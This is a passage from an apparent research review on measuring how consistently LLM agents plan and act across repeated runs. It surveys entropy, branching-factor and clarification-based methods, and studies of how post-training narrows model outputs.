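This much variation could easily hide an ambiguity in the instruction. If ten runs follow two different sequences, the entropy is between 0.47 bits (a nine-to-one split) and 1 bit (an even split). With four sequences, it is between 1.36 and 1.97 bits. An even split between two readings of an instruction adds only 1 bit, and these agents often vary by at least that much on a question with one right answer.

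Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was right on 71.7% of the questions where its runs diverged early and 85.8% of those where they diverged later. Mehta suggests that the first search query largely determines the rest of the run.

Sampling settings also mattered. In a smaller test with 20 questions and five runs each, Claude and Gemini followed the same sequence in all five runs of each question at temperature 0, while Llama still averaged 2.3 different sequences per question. Accuracy hardly changed with temperature. In the main experiment, Gemini at first repeated the same sequence in over 99% of runs, even at a temperature of 0.7, because its provider did not fully apply that setting until Mehta changed another setting. Entropy calculated from those early runs would have been almost zero for every question.

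### Difficulty and openness

Even a clearly worded question can make an agent's runs vary if it is hard. The agent may not find what it needs, so it searches again or returns to an earlier document, and two runs can diverge at each extra step. For each of the four models, questions that took more steps tended to produce more distinct sequences, with rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.74.

To see how much of the link between consistency and accuracy came from difficulty, Mehta grouped the questions by how often the four models got them right. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate each model was on consistent questions (at most two sequences) than on inconsistent ones (four or more).

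| Model | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 | −0.5 | 6.4 | −5.8 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 16.5 | 34.3 | −4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 | −5.6 |

The gap shrinks within every group, so difficulty accounts for a good part of the overall relationship. The negative figures for hard questions come partly from the marking, which rejected some correct answers for their wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". With more lenient marking, all four gaps were positive. But about 70% of the consistent answers marked wrong on hard questions really were wrong.

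The count also rises when the agent is free to choose its method, such as which of two documents to open first. Mehta's count of sequences doesn't separate this from difficulty, so a fair baseline has to come from instructions of similar difficulty that allow a similar choice of methods.

### The same tools with different arguments

When an agent uses software tools, each action has a name, such as "send email", and *arguments*, such as the recipient and the message. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compared names and arguments separately across repeated runs. Six models each did 19 office-style tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

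The score for tool sequences counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into another, divides by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1. This score resembles the distances that planning researchers use, but does not measure what the actions achieve. The score for arguments is the share of argument values that two calls at the same step have in common. The average scores over pairs of runs were 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments.

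| Type of task | Tool sequence | Arguments | Distinct tool sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.6 |
| Several tools combined | 0.90 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| Finding data | 0.89 | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| Calculation | 0.84 | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.79 | 0.52 | 2.4 |

The ambiguous tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", had the lowest scores. But they averaged only 2.4 distinct tool sequences, compared with 2.2 for clear tasks that combined several tools. There were only four ambiguous tasks, and they were not reworded versions of the clear ones, so they could differ in ways other than ambiguity. Llama 3.3 70B's tool-sequence score fell to 0.54 on these tasks, while all the proprietary models stayed above 0.80, which suggests that each of them usually handled even an open request the same way.

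A measure based on tool names alone can miss the part of a plan that the person cares about. Suppose an agent carries out the dinner request ten times, and each time it searches for restaurants, books a table and emails the team. It books Da Marco in five runs and the Thai restaurant in the other five, and it words every email differently.

| What has to match | Clusters | Trajectory entropy |
|---|---|---|
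| Tool names | One group of 10 | 0 bits |
| Tool names and restaurant | Two groups of 5 | 1 bit |
| Tool names and every argument | Ten groups of 1 | 3.32 bits |

The way an agent's activity is recorded can also produce an entropy of zero. Arigbabu built the same course-planning agent in two software frameworks and ran each version once on each of three requests. Trajectory entropy was 0 for both versions because the recording format reduced every run to the same five planning stages. Arigbabu notes that this does not show the two versions behaved identically.

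Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless. Where a model's tool sequences were more consistent than the median, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Consistency of arguments did not predict correctness. But this result depends on how Yagubyan scored the runs. A run failed if it missed a required tool, so some of the link between consistent tool sequences and correctness comes from the scoring itself. The scoring also checked only a few key arguments, and on the meeting-preparation task it accepted any call that listed the calendar, so it would miss many differences in arguments that matter to the person who gave the instruction.

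### Comparing decisions instead of whole runs

Counting identical trajectories is too strict for long tasks. If one run looks around the kitchen first and then does what the others did, it counts as a different trajectory. Comparing runs step by step doesn't solve this, because the extra action shifts every later action by one step.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, compare only actions that agents took in the same situation:

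1. The agent does the task ten times.
2. GraphACM describes each situation as a state, which covers things like where the agent is, what it is holding and what it has already found out. It merges identical states from different runs.
3. At every state that at least two runs reached, it calculates the share of pairs of runs that took the same action.
4. It averages these shares, giving more weight to states that more runs visited. A state that only one run visited scores 0.

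In one household task, the agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs of runs agreed and the score at the start was 0.44. All ten runs later reached a second countertop and took identical actions from there, so the score was 1 at every remaining state. GraphACM therefore shows that the runs disagreed only about how to search.

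The score is closely related to entropy. If the agent takes action a with probability p(a) in some state, the expected agreement is Σ p(a)², and −log₂ Σ p(a)² is the *Rényi entropy of order two*. For an even choice between two actions, this is 1 bit, the same as the Shannon entropy. For a 90:10 choice, it is 0.29 bits, while the Shannon entropy is 0.47. Rényi entropy of order two is less sensitive to rare actions, which is a drawback if a rare action reflects a second reading of the instruction.

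Ma and colleagues tested whether an agent's consistency across runs could separate tasks it usually completed from tasks it usually failed. Given a random task of each kind, GraphACM ranked the two correctly 81% of the time, averaged over three models and three benchmarks. Entropy that grouped only identical trajectories did so 63% of the time. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps and runs averaged 16 to 28 steps, this entropy was no better than guessing, probably because almost every run was unique.

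GraphACM was least successful on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Most visits consist of searching, opening a product, choosing options and buying, so an agent can repeat the same steps and buy the wrong item every time.

*Recursive Semantic Divergence* corrects a different problem. A count of whole trajectories treats two runs that differ only in their last step the same as two runs with nothing in common. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, instead add up the disagreement between two runs that start from the same state s:

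U(s,s) = E[Σ γᵗ d(aₜ, a′ₜ)]

Here aₜ and a′ₜ are the two runs' actions at step t, counted from 0. A language model judges each pair of actions, and d is 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. E is the average over pairs of runs. The factor γ, set to 0.8, gives later steps less weight. Abichandani and colleagues train a small network to predict U from the conversation so far, so an agent can get a score before it finishes the task.

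In their example, one run books a hotel and then a flight, another books the flight and then the hotel, and both end with the same confirmation. The runs contradict each other at the first two steps, so the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8. Because the measure does not realign the steps, it counts a harmless change of order as a serious disagreement. Two three-step runs that contradict each other only at the last step score 0.64. This weighting seems wrong for many instructions to agents, because a payment or email that can't be undone often comes last.

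The judge was also strict about arguments, and treated 93.9% of pairs that used the same tool with different arguments as contradictions.

Abichandani and colleagues also trained models to lower this measure. On one benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model's divergence fell from 0.672 to 0.317 with the same instructions. On another, where divergence hardly changed overall, training made the model fail one task more often and more consistently.

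### Plans before acting and runs afterwards

A trajectory also depends on what the agent finds along the way. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, give a general formula for this. They treat a trajectory as a series of actions, each followed by an *observation*, such as a tool's result or a reply from the user. For a fixed instruction and starting situation, their formula becomes

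H(trajectory|i) = Σ [H(Aₜ | history) + H(Oₜ | history, Aₜ)]

where Aₜ is the action at step t, Oₜ is the observation that follows and the history is everything before it. The action terms measure how much the agent's choices vary, and the observation terms measure how much the environment's responses vary.

Suppose the agent always tries Da Marco first and books the Thai restaurant if Da Marco is full, which happens half the time. The written plan is the same every time, so plan entropy is 0, but trajectory entropy is 1 bit, all of it from observing whether Da Marco is full. Plan entropy can also be higher than trajectory entropy. Suppose half the written plans name Da Marco and half name the Thai restaurant, so plan entropy is 1 bit. If every run starts by checking which restaurant has a free table, and only the Thai restaurant does, all ten runs may be identical.

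Oh and colleagues leave open how to tell free choice of means from a lack of knowledge in the action terms.

Agents also depart from their written plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write a plan and then gave it to a general-purpose agent to carry out. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 12% to 68% of runs completed the planned steps in order, with extra steps allowed in between. Agents followed long plans least often. On a set of web tasks, Qwen3.6 kept to 31.5% of its plans with four or five steps but only 4.2% of those with more than ten. The study scored runs with an automatic matching rule, so some apparent failures may be matching errors.

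The environment can also supply a default. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, gave customer-service agents lists of account records and noted which record they opened first. With no plan to follow, GPT-5.6 Luna opened the record at the top of a retail customer's list first 96.7% of the time. When the list was reversed, it never opened that record first. The entropy of whether it opens that record first is at most 0.21 bits in either order, but almost 1 bit if the two orders are mixed. The low entropy reflected the order of the list more than anything in the customer's request.

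An agent given the same plan can still succeed on one run and fail on another. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, had agents repeat desktop tasks three times. Even with a temperature of 0 and the same plan each time, the agent UI-TARS succeeded in 26.4% of runs but completed only 16.9% of tasks all three times.

They also rewrote the instructions to state exactly what counted as success. The last column shows the part of the success rate that came from tasks the agent completed only once or twice.

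| Model and instruction | Successful runs | Tasks completed all three times | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original | 57.6% | 45.4% | 12.2 |
| GPT-5, clarified | 68.1% | 57.6% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, original | 70.2% | 61.2% | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, clarified | 73.1% | 67.3% | 5.8 |
| Kimi 2.5, original | 50.8% | 35.7% | 15.1 |
| Kimi 2.5, clarified | 55.5% | 38.2% | 17.3 |

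Clearer instructions raised every model's success rate, but inconsistency fell only slightly for GPT-5 and rose for Kimi. Most of the inconsistency in the original runs therefore probably had causes other than ambiguity. Sampling written plans before the agent acts would at least prevent the environment's responses from affecting the measurement.

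## Models before and after post-training

Some models produce much more varied plans than others for the same task, but it is hard to say why when models from different companies differ in so many ways. A cleaner comparison uses the same model before and after post-training. A *base model* has learned only to predict text, and *post-training* turns it into an assistant, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model preferred one. Some developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results.

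Suppose a base model's plans for "Book the team a dinner on Friday" split 50:30:20 between a restaurant, catering and a poll, as in the original example. After post-training, the split is 95:4:1, and plan entropy has fallen from 1.49 bits to 0.32. The manager's instruction is the same and leaves out as much as before, so the fall must come from the change in the model.

In terms of Bayes' rule, post-training can change both the model's prior, which is how probable it finds each plan before seeing the instruction, and how well it interprets the instruction. A drop in entropy therefore doesn't by itself show that the prior has become stronger. A base model might treat the dinner request as the start of an email thread and write a colleague's reply, so some of the variety in its responses may come from misreading the request rather than from different plans. Short, open prompts largely avoid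 this problem, because a model that fully understands "Think of a food" can rule out anything that isn't a food but has no reason in the prompt to prefer one food to another.

### One topic for "Think of a food"

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used eight prompts of this kind, each asking for a food, a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher or an invention. They sampled 50 completions of each prompt at temperature 1 from a base model and from its post-trained version, and recorded each completion's topic. In all eight domains, the post-trained model's most common topic appeared in more of its completions than the base model's did, and its completions covered fewer topics.

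If nearly all completions have the same topic, the model has in effect chosen that topic before writing the first word. G. and Lindsey tested this by forcing the model to start with a different topic. They took the opening "Haggis is" from the model's answer to "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They then had the model continue from that opening after either the same prompt or "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". For each prompt, they sampled ten continuations and measured the average entropy of the next token.

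In every domain, the post-trained model's entropy was higher when the forced opening followed the open prompt. The base model showed the reverse. G. and Lindsey's explanation is that the post-trained model had already settled on another food, so the haggis opening was unexpected, while for the base model the opening narrowed an open choice. If the post-trained result arose only because an essay on haggis is easier to predict after a request for haggis, the base model should have shown it too.

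G. and Lindsey also looked for the chosen topic inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them later. They let the model write about a food of its own choice, then replaced the stored results for the open prompt with those for "Describe haggis". When they asked whether someone else had written the start of its answer, the model now wrongly answered yes. The replacement had this effect in all eight domains, but only when made at the right moment. They conclude that the stored results include an intended topic. This is weaker evidence than the forced openings, because "Describe haggis" names its topic. A model could detect that its essay on pizza doesn't match a request for haggis without having formed an intention of its own.

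Post-training made the model more certain about only some kinds of text. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median entropy of the next token was about 0.03 bits on its own chat answers but 2.5 bits on ordinary web text. Across five post-trained models, entropy was also lower in the assistant's turns than in the user's. An agent writes its plans as the assistant, so plan entropy is measured where the model's predictions are most concentrated. But an agent's context also contains tool results and files that the model did not write, and G. and Lindsey did not test how these affect entropy.

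### Branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many ways forward a model has at each token. Their *branching factor* is

B = 2^(H/N)

where H is the entropy, in bits, of the whole output for a given prompt, and N is the output's length in tokens. (They use natural logarithms and powers of e, which give the same B.) If a model always chooses evenly between two tokens, B is 2. If it never has a choice, B is 1.

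Post-training typically reduced B, the effective number of choices per token, by a factor of 2 to 5. The fall was largest at the start of the output, where B could drop from about 12 to 1.2, equivalent to a drop in entropy from 3.6 to 0.26 bits per token. These estimates used 50 outputs per prompt, mostly from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks that included exam questions, news articles and stories.

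This doesn't mean the model had dropped nine-tenths of its possible plans, because assistants often begin with a stock phrase such as "Sure", which makes the first few tokens much less varied without deciding anything about the dinner. But Yang and colleagues think these phrases matter because they lead into narrow continuations that the base model already contains. To test this, they had the base version of Llama 3 70B write an answer, with a much smaller post-trained model supplying one word whenever the base model had low confidence in the next token. The branching factor fell quickly, even though the base model still wrote most of the text.

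Like entropy over word sequences, branching factor does not account for meaning. An even choice between two synonyms gives a B of 2, while writing "book" 99% of the time and "cancel" 1% of the time gives only 1.06. Branching factor also does not show where in a text the choices occur. Two even choices between two tokens give the same B as one even choice among four tokens followed by a token with no alternative, although in the second case the whole text is determined once the first token is chosen.

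Yang and colleagues also compared the effect of post-training with the effects of the model's size, its generation and the amount of information in the prompt. Post-training had the largest effect, accounting for at least nearly 80% of the total on every task. Adding information to the prompt sometimes lowered the branching factor, as with longer extracts from a news article, and sometimes raised it, as with longer lists of forbidden words.

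That is a problem for plan entropy, which is supposed to fall as an instruction becomes more complete. But the comparison doesn't test this directly, because some of the added information was worked examples for exam questions, which don't fill a gap in the request.

In one small experiment, models generated the next step of a plan. The prompt described a task (such as a warehouse robot carrying a fragile package through a corridor), the current situation and a partial plan, and ended with a message about what had just happened. The branching factor was higher when the message reported a cart blocking the corridor than when it reported normal progress. The increase was smallest, and sometimes almost zero, in the most heavily post-trained models. They may have had a strong default for dealing with obstacles, or there may have been one obviously sensible response.

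### Ten answers in one cluster

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) came closest to the calculation behind plan entropy. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions from the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B, then clustered the answers.

| Measure | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with all ten answers in one cluster | 1.0% | 28.5% |
| Average number of clusters | 9.26 | 3.58 |
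| Average entropy | 3.11 bits | 1.20 bits |

The difference is large, but the clustering probably exaggerates the base model's variety. Liu grouped two answers together if they shared enough pairs of adjacent characters, so answers with the same meaning but different wording could fall into separate clusters. The base model averaged 9.26 clusters out of a possible ten, so almost every answer counted as unique, and some of that variety must have been in the wording.

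Liu tried other ways of clustering, but only on post-trained models. Clustering answers that entailed each other put all ten in one cluster for 6% to 9% of questions. Comparing vectors that represented the answers' meanings did so for 79% of the full set of 790 questions. Raising the answer limit from 40 tokens to 200 lowered the post-trained model's single-cluster rate under character overlap from 32% to 8% on 50 questions.

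In *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), other researchers found a loss of variety without using clusters. They measured how surprising each further answer is to a language model that has seen the earlier ones. For OLMo 2 7B, this measure fell at every stage from the base model to the final one, in comparisons they had specified in advance. The direction of Liu's result therefore seems right, even if the size of the gap is doubtful.

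### Differences between training recipes

How much variety a model loses depends on how its developers trained it. The table shows the share of questions with a single cluster in three of Liu's comparisons.

| Base model and final model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B and its post-trained version | 1.0% | Not available | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B and Zephyr | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
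| Llama 3.1 8B and Tulu 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Qwen3-14B is about twice the size of the other two, so its higher rate may not come from the training recipe alone. Zephyr and Tulu 3 are closer in size, but their rates correspond to eight and one of the 200 questions, respectively. Liu attributes most of the collapse to preference training. But Zephyr's average number of clusters fell about as much during supervised fine-tuning (from 9.28 to 8.63) as during preference training (from 8.63 to 8.01).

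Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used models better suited to separating the stages. The developers of Olmo 3 released two assistants that went through the same three stages with different data. One was trained to reason at length on the outputs of two other models, while the other was trained to answer directly on data from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning.

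The reasoning model lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and very little afterwards. The direct model lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and another 23 points in preference training. The two models ended with 38% and 34% of the original variety. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%. Most of the narrowing seems to have come from training on the data in the earlier stages, though no single stage was responsible in every case.

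After post-training, variety of wording stayed the same or rose while variety of meaning fell. On a story-writing task, the reasoning model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Character-level clustering can therefore make a base model's plans look more varied than they are, and it can also hide how similar a post-trained model's plans are. For example, ten plans from a post-trained model could be worded differently but all describe the same dinner.

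### Sensible and arbitrary defaults

The loss of variety could be a benefit. Developers train assistants on people's examples and preferences, so a model may learn what users usually mean. Suppose that of every 100 managers who send the dinner request, 90 want a restaurant and 10 want catering. A model that always books a restaurant satisfies 90 of them, while one that plans a restaurant 90% of the time and catering 10% of the time satisfies only 82 on average, because it sometimes makes the wrong choice for managers in both groups.

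This defends the model's behaviour well, but it doesn't justify using plan entropy to measure how underspecified the instruction is, because the ten managers who wanted catering sent the same words as the other 90. When entropy is low, an agent can often go ahead without asking if its default is sensible, but if the default is arbitrary, it will confidently do something that few people wanted.

Post-training reduces the variety of a model's outputs partly by removing mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety among all outputs with the variety among correct ones. On short Python exercises, 38% of the lost variety was among correct programs, and the rest came from fewer mistakes. On prompts with formatting rules, however, 83% was among outputs that followed the rules.

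Stories also improved as they became more alike. The base model wrote the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories per prompt and the two assistants about 2.6, but another language model, judging overall quality, preferred the assistants' stories over 97% of the time. A well-written story can still be wrong for a particular reader, just as an excellent Italian restaurant is wrong for a team that wanted to eat in the office.

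In other cases, the user can't have wanted concentrated answers. Someone who asks for a random digit wants all ten digits to be about equally likely, which would give an entropy of 3.32 bits. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, studied 15 requests of this kind, each with 100 phrasings. The base models' answers depended heavily on the phrasing. After supervised fine-tuning, the models produced nearly the same uneven distribution for every phrasing, and it closely matched one that the base model had already produced for a single phrasing. Later training mostly made the most common answers even more common. If training had taught the models what these users wanted, the distribution should have become more even.

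Researchers could test whether a default is sensible by collecting the same instruction from many people, asking each what they wanted before showing them any plans, and comparing the answers with the model's choice. A sensible default would match the most common wish, and do so more often than the base model's most probable plan. None of these comparisons of base and post-trained models includes such a test, and they measure topics, answers and tokens, not the plans of agents that carry out tasks.

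A sensible default should stay the same when something irrelevant to the user changes, so what makes defaults change gives some indirect evidence of whether they are sensible. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) reports on puzzles with several equally valid solutions. When a puzzle had two solutions, the more frequent one made up 78% to 88% of models' valid answers, compared with about 57% expected from choosing evenly at random over 32 attempts. Changing how the puzzle presented its facts could change which solution was more frequent, which suggests that the choice was arbitrary.

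The output format can have the same effect. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) examines 144 cases in which a model kept giving an unusual answer, such as always naming gouda when asked for a cheese. Asking for the answer in JSON significantly changed the distribution of answers in 76 of them. Agents often write their tool calls in JSON, so a default measured in ordinary chat may not be the one the agent acts on. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, found that models' preferences, though strong and reproducible, could also change radically with seemingly unimportant details of the question.

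A sensible default should change when the user's circumstances do. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) describes a test of this in which researchers ask the same questions in English and Chinese, without naming a country, and record which country's institutions each answer assumes. Language is an unreliable clue to where the user lives, since an English speaker may live in India or Ireland. A model that always assumed American rules would have low entropy and often be right, but its consistency would not help a user in Dublin.

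In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026), nine models chose flights, restaurants and products. Each model's favourites stabilised quickly over repeated samples, but the models disagreed substantially with one another, and the choice of model affected the results more than the wording of the prompt did. If post-training had taught every model what people usually want, their defaults should have been similar. At most one of several conflicting favourites can be the most popular choice in any one group of users, so some of the models must have had the wrong default for that group, even though their choices were consistent.

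But models can also agree on a choice when there is no reason to prefer it. On one type of puzzle with several valid solutions, pairs of models had the same favourite 63% to 81% of the time, compared with about 30% if one of the two had chosen evenly among the solutions. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that when 44 models were asked to name a tree, 94% of the answers were oak. Sampling plans from several models could therefore reveal a default that only one of them has, but might miss one that they all share.

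## Telling a clear instruction from a strong prior

More samples cannot show why a model's plans agree, so researchers have to change something else, such as the instruction's wording, what the model knows about the goal, or the model itself. The methods below weren't designed to interpret plan entropy, and most of their tests used short answers, but each adds information that a single set of sampled plans doesn't contain.

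### Changing the instruction

If a plan comes from the model's default, it should survive a change of wording. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, turn this idea into a number. One model writes K alternative instructions without seeing the output, and another calculates how probable the output is under each of them. If the output is a plan, the score is

TSS = log₂ [ p(P|i) / ( (1/K) Σ p(P|iₖ) ) ]

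where i is the true instruction and iₖ is one of the alternatives. (The paper uses natural logarithms and also includes an input, such as a passage to summarise.) The average score over a model's plans estimates information gain, with the alternatives standing in for the prior.

The table shows the score for three made-up cases, each with four alternatives.

| Instruction and plan | Alternatives | Probability under the instruction | Average under the alternatives | TSS |
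|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Book the team a dinner on Friday", a restaurant | Other vague requests for a team meal | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 bits |
| "Book a table for eight at Da Marco", that table | Other vague requests for a team meal | 0.98 | 0.0125 | 6.3 bits |
| "Book the team a dinner on Friday", a restaurant | Unrelated tasks, such as summarising the calendar | 0.98 | 0.001 | 9.9 bits |

The score separates the default from the precise instruction when the alternatives are other meal requests. But the vague request scores higher against unrelated tasks than the precise one did against other meal requests, because its words at least establish that the task is a dinner.

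Kadasi and colleagues know about this problem. Their second version, TSS++, keeps only the alternatives that make the output most probable. But for the Da Marco request, the best alternative by that standard is a paraphrase, such as "Reserve Da Marco for eight". The plan is just as probable under the paraphrase, so a clear instruction would appear to contribute nothing. For plans, the useful alternatives are about the same topic and differ in the detail being studied.

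Like information gain in general, the score is also close to zero for a clear request for what the model would have done anyway.

Kadasi and colleagues wanted to choose good training examples, and their results give little evidence about whether the score detects missing information. They trained three small models on 5% of each of three datasets. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the best selection method was a version of their score and beat random selection. The average gain over all nine was 0.7 points on the sum of four benchmark scores, or less than 0.2 points per benchmark. They also picked the best method after seeing the results, which favours their methods over the single random baseline.

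*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gives better evidence that rewording can reveal a gap. It describes a puzzle in which a helper tells a worker which piece to place. The researchers rewrote the helper's instructions at four levels, from overspecified to vague. As the wording became vaguer, models chose the right piece less often and the entropy of their reported beliefs rose. But when the researchers made the pieces harder to tell apart, accuracy fell sharply and entropy barely moved. An instruction can become ambiguous because the situation has changed, and the models' reported beliefs mostly didn't reflect that.

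### Adding clarifications

A researcher can also look for a hidden reading by stating it outright. The method of Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, works like this:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the input. If a question asks for the president of "this country", one clarification says that the country is the US.
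2. The model under test answers each clarified version several times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning.
3. The entropy of all the answers together splits into the disagreement between the clarified versions and the average entropy within each version.

This is the same split as the one between doubt about the reading and free choice of means, with clarifications in place of readings.

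Suppose a model orders catering in only 1% of its plans for the dinner request. In a sample of thirty plans, none would order catering 74% of the time. If the clarifying model writes "The team will eat in the office", the planning model will presumably order catering every time. If the other clarification is "The team will eat out", the disagreement is 1 bit, even though the thirty plans sampled without a clarification probably had an entropy of 0.

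Hou and colleagues tested whether the disagreement was higher for ambiguous inputs than for clear ones. The table gives the share of random pairs that each method ranked correctly; guessing would score 50%.

| Method | AmbigQA questions | Instructions written to be ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 55% | 66% |
| Disagreement, with clarifications from a model | 72% | 81% |
| Disagreement, with clarifications from the dataset | 90% | 97% |

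The model tested, GPT-3.5, is now very old, but it gave all the answers, so the better scores came from the clarifications and not from a more capable model. Changing the worked examples in the prompt instead of clarifying the question did little better than chance on AmbigQA, at 54% to 55%.

The gap between results with generated clarifications and those with clarifications from the dataset shows how much the method depends on generating the right reading. Hou and colleagues note that the ambiguities in AmbigQA are often subtle, and that some become apparent only after reading Wikipedia. If the clarifying model never generates the reading of a meal in the office, the disagreement will be 0 for the same reason that the plan entropy was.

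The method can also overestimate ambiguity. If a clarifying model lists five possible dinners, including a picnic, and each counts equally and leads to its own plan, the disagreement is 2.3 bits. That would be misleading if 95 managers in 100 meant a restaurant. Similarly, "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but that meaning is very unlikely.

That example comes from *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025). Zhang and Choi also sorted a sample of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA by hand and found that 44% had several valid answers, as with the year in which West Germany won the World Cup. Clarifying such a question means choosing one of the answers. A model could likewise "clarify" a request for any of four restaurants by naming each restaurant in turn. The method would then report 2 bits of doubt about the goal, even though the manager had left the choice open.

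### Simulating the author's reply

Zhang and Choi's INTENT-SIM has a model play both the assistant and the user. The model writes one clarifying question and then ten possible replies from the user. A smaller model groups the replies by meaning, and INTENT-SIM computes the entropy over the groups.

One of their examples is translating "There, on the trunk" into French, which has different words for a car trunk and a storage trunk. The model generated a question about which type the user meant. Six of ten simulated replies meant the back of a car and four meant a box, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. For a question about how many Grammy awards Whitney Houston has, the replies split 80:20 between awards won and nominations, which gives 0.72 bits. The replies give some indication of how common each reading is, which a list of clarifications does not.

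Zhang and Choi tested whether this entropy could identify the inputs where clarification would correct a wrong output. This is harder than detecting ambiguity, because the model may already have guessed the right reading, or may still be wrong after clarification. INTENT-SIM beat ordinary entropy over outputs in four of six combinations of task and model. But its scores ranged from 50% to 63%, so even the best was not far above chance.

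The result depends on the one question the model asks. If it responds to the dinner request by asking about the budget, the replies will vary in price but won't show where the team will eat.

The simulated users can have strong defaults too. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment where a model answered opinion-survey questions in the role of particular kinds of people. The researchers sampled 50 answers for each of 100 combinations of person and question, and in 57 combinations all 50 answers were the same. In another test, they told the model what mix of answers to produce, and it still gave a single answer in over 94% of calls. Ten simulated managers may therefore all want a restaurant because that is the model's default. As the title suggests, models can be better at describing a distribution than at sampling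 from it, so it may work better to ask the model how many managers in a hundred would want each kind of dinner.

### Asking several models

If a default is specific to one model, other models given the same instruction should answer differently. CLAIM, a system by Yang and colleagues, takes one answer from each of five models from different developers and computes the entropy over those answers. If four models agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.50 nats (0.72 bits). This is just above the system's threshold of 0.45 nats, so one differing answer is enough to suggest a clarifying question.

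They also compared five different models with repeated samples from one model. The table shows the share of queries each approach flagged as needing clarification.

| Test set | Actually need clarification | Flagged, one model | Flagged, five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 62% | 54% | 78% |
| IN3 | 88% | 34% | 73% |
| CLAMBER | 50% | 31% | 61% |

Of the three datasets, IN3 is the most relevant to plan entropy because it consists of vague instructions to agents. One model's answers agreed with each other on most of these instructions, and switching to five models more than doubled the share flagged as needing clarification. But on the other two datasets, five models flagged more queries than needed clarification. The table also doesn't show whether either approach flagged the right queries.

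Other results suggest that disagreement alone is a poor guide to whether an instruction needs clarification. Yang and colleagues trained one version of their system using only the entropy signal, and it decided this correctly for 49% of CLAMBER queries, half of which need clarification. Training on both entropy and a model's judgement of the query's text raised this to 62%. The two signals conflicted on 28% of queries in IN3 and 47% in ClariLM-test. Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to missing information, as they did on about half of Orchid's clear programming tasks.

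Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a clear instruction than it seems, because the models are not independent. Developers train them on much of the same public text, in which a team dinner usually takes place at a restaurant. They may then use similar human ratings, or train one model on another's outputs. Five models could therefore share a default that did not come from the instruction.

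Researchers have measured this dependence mainly through errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally skilled forecasters reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones, compared with 1.9 to 2.5 for three people.

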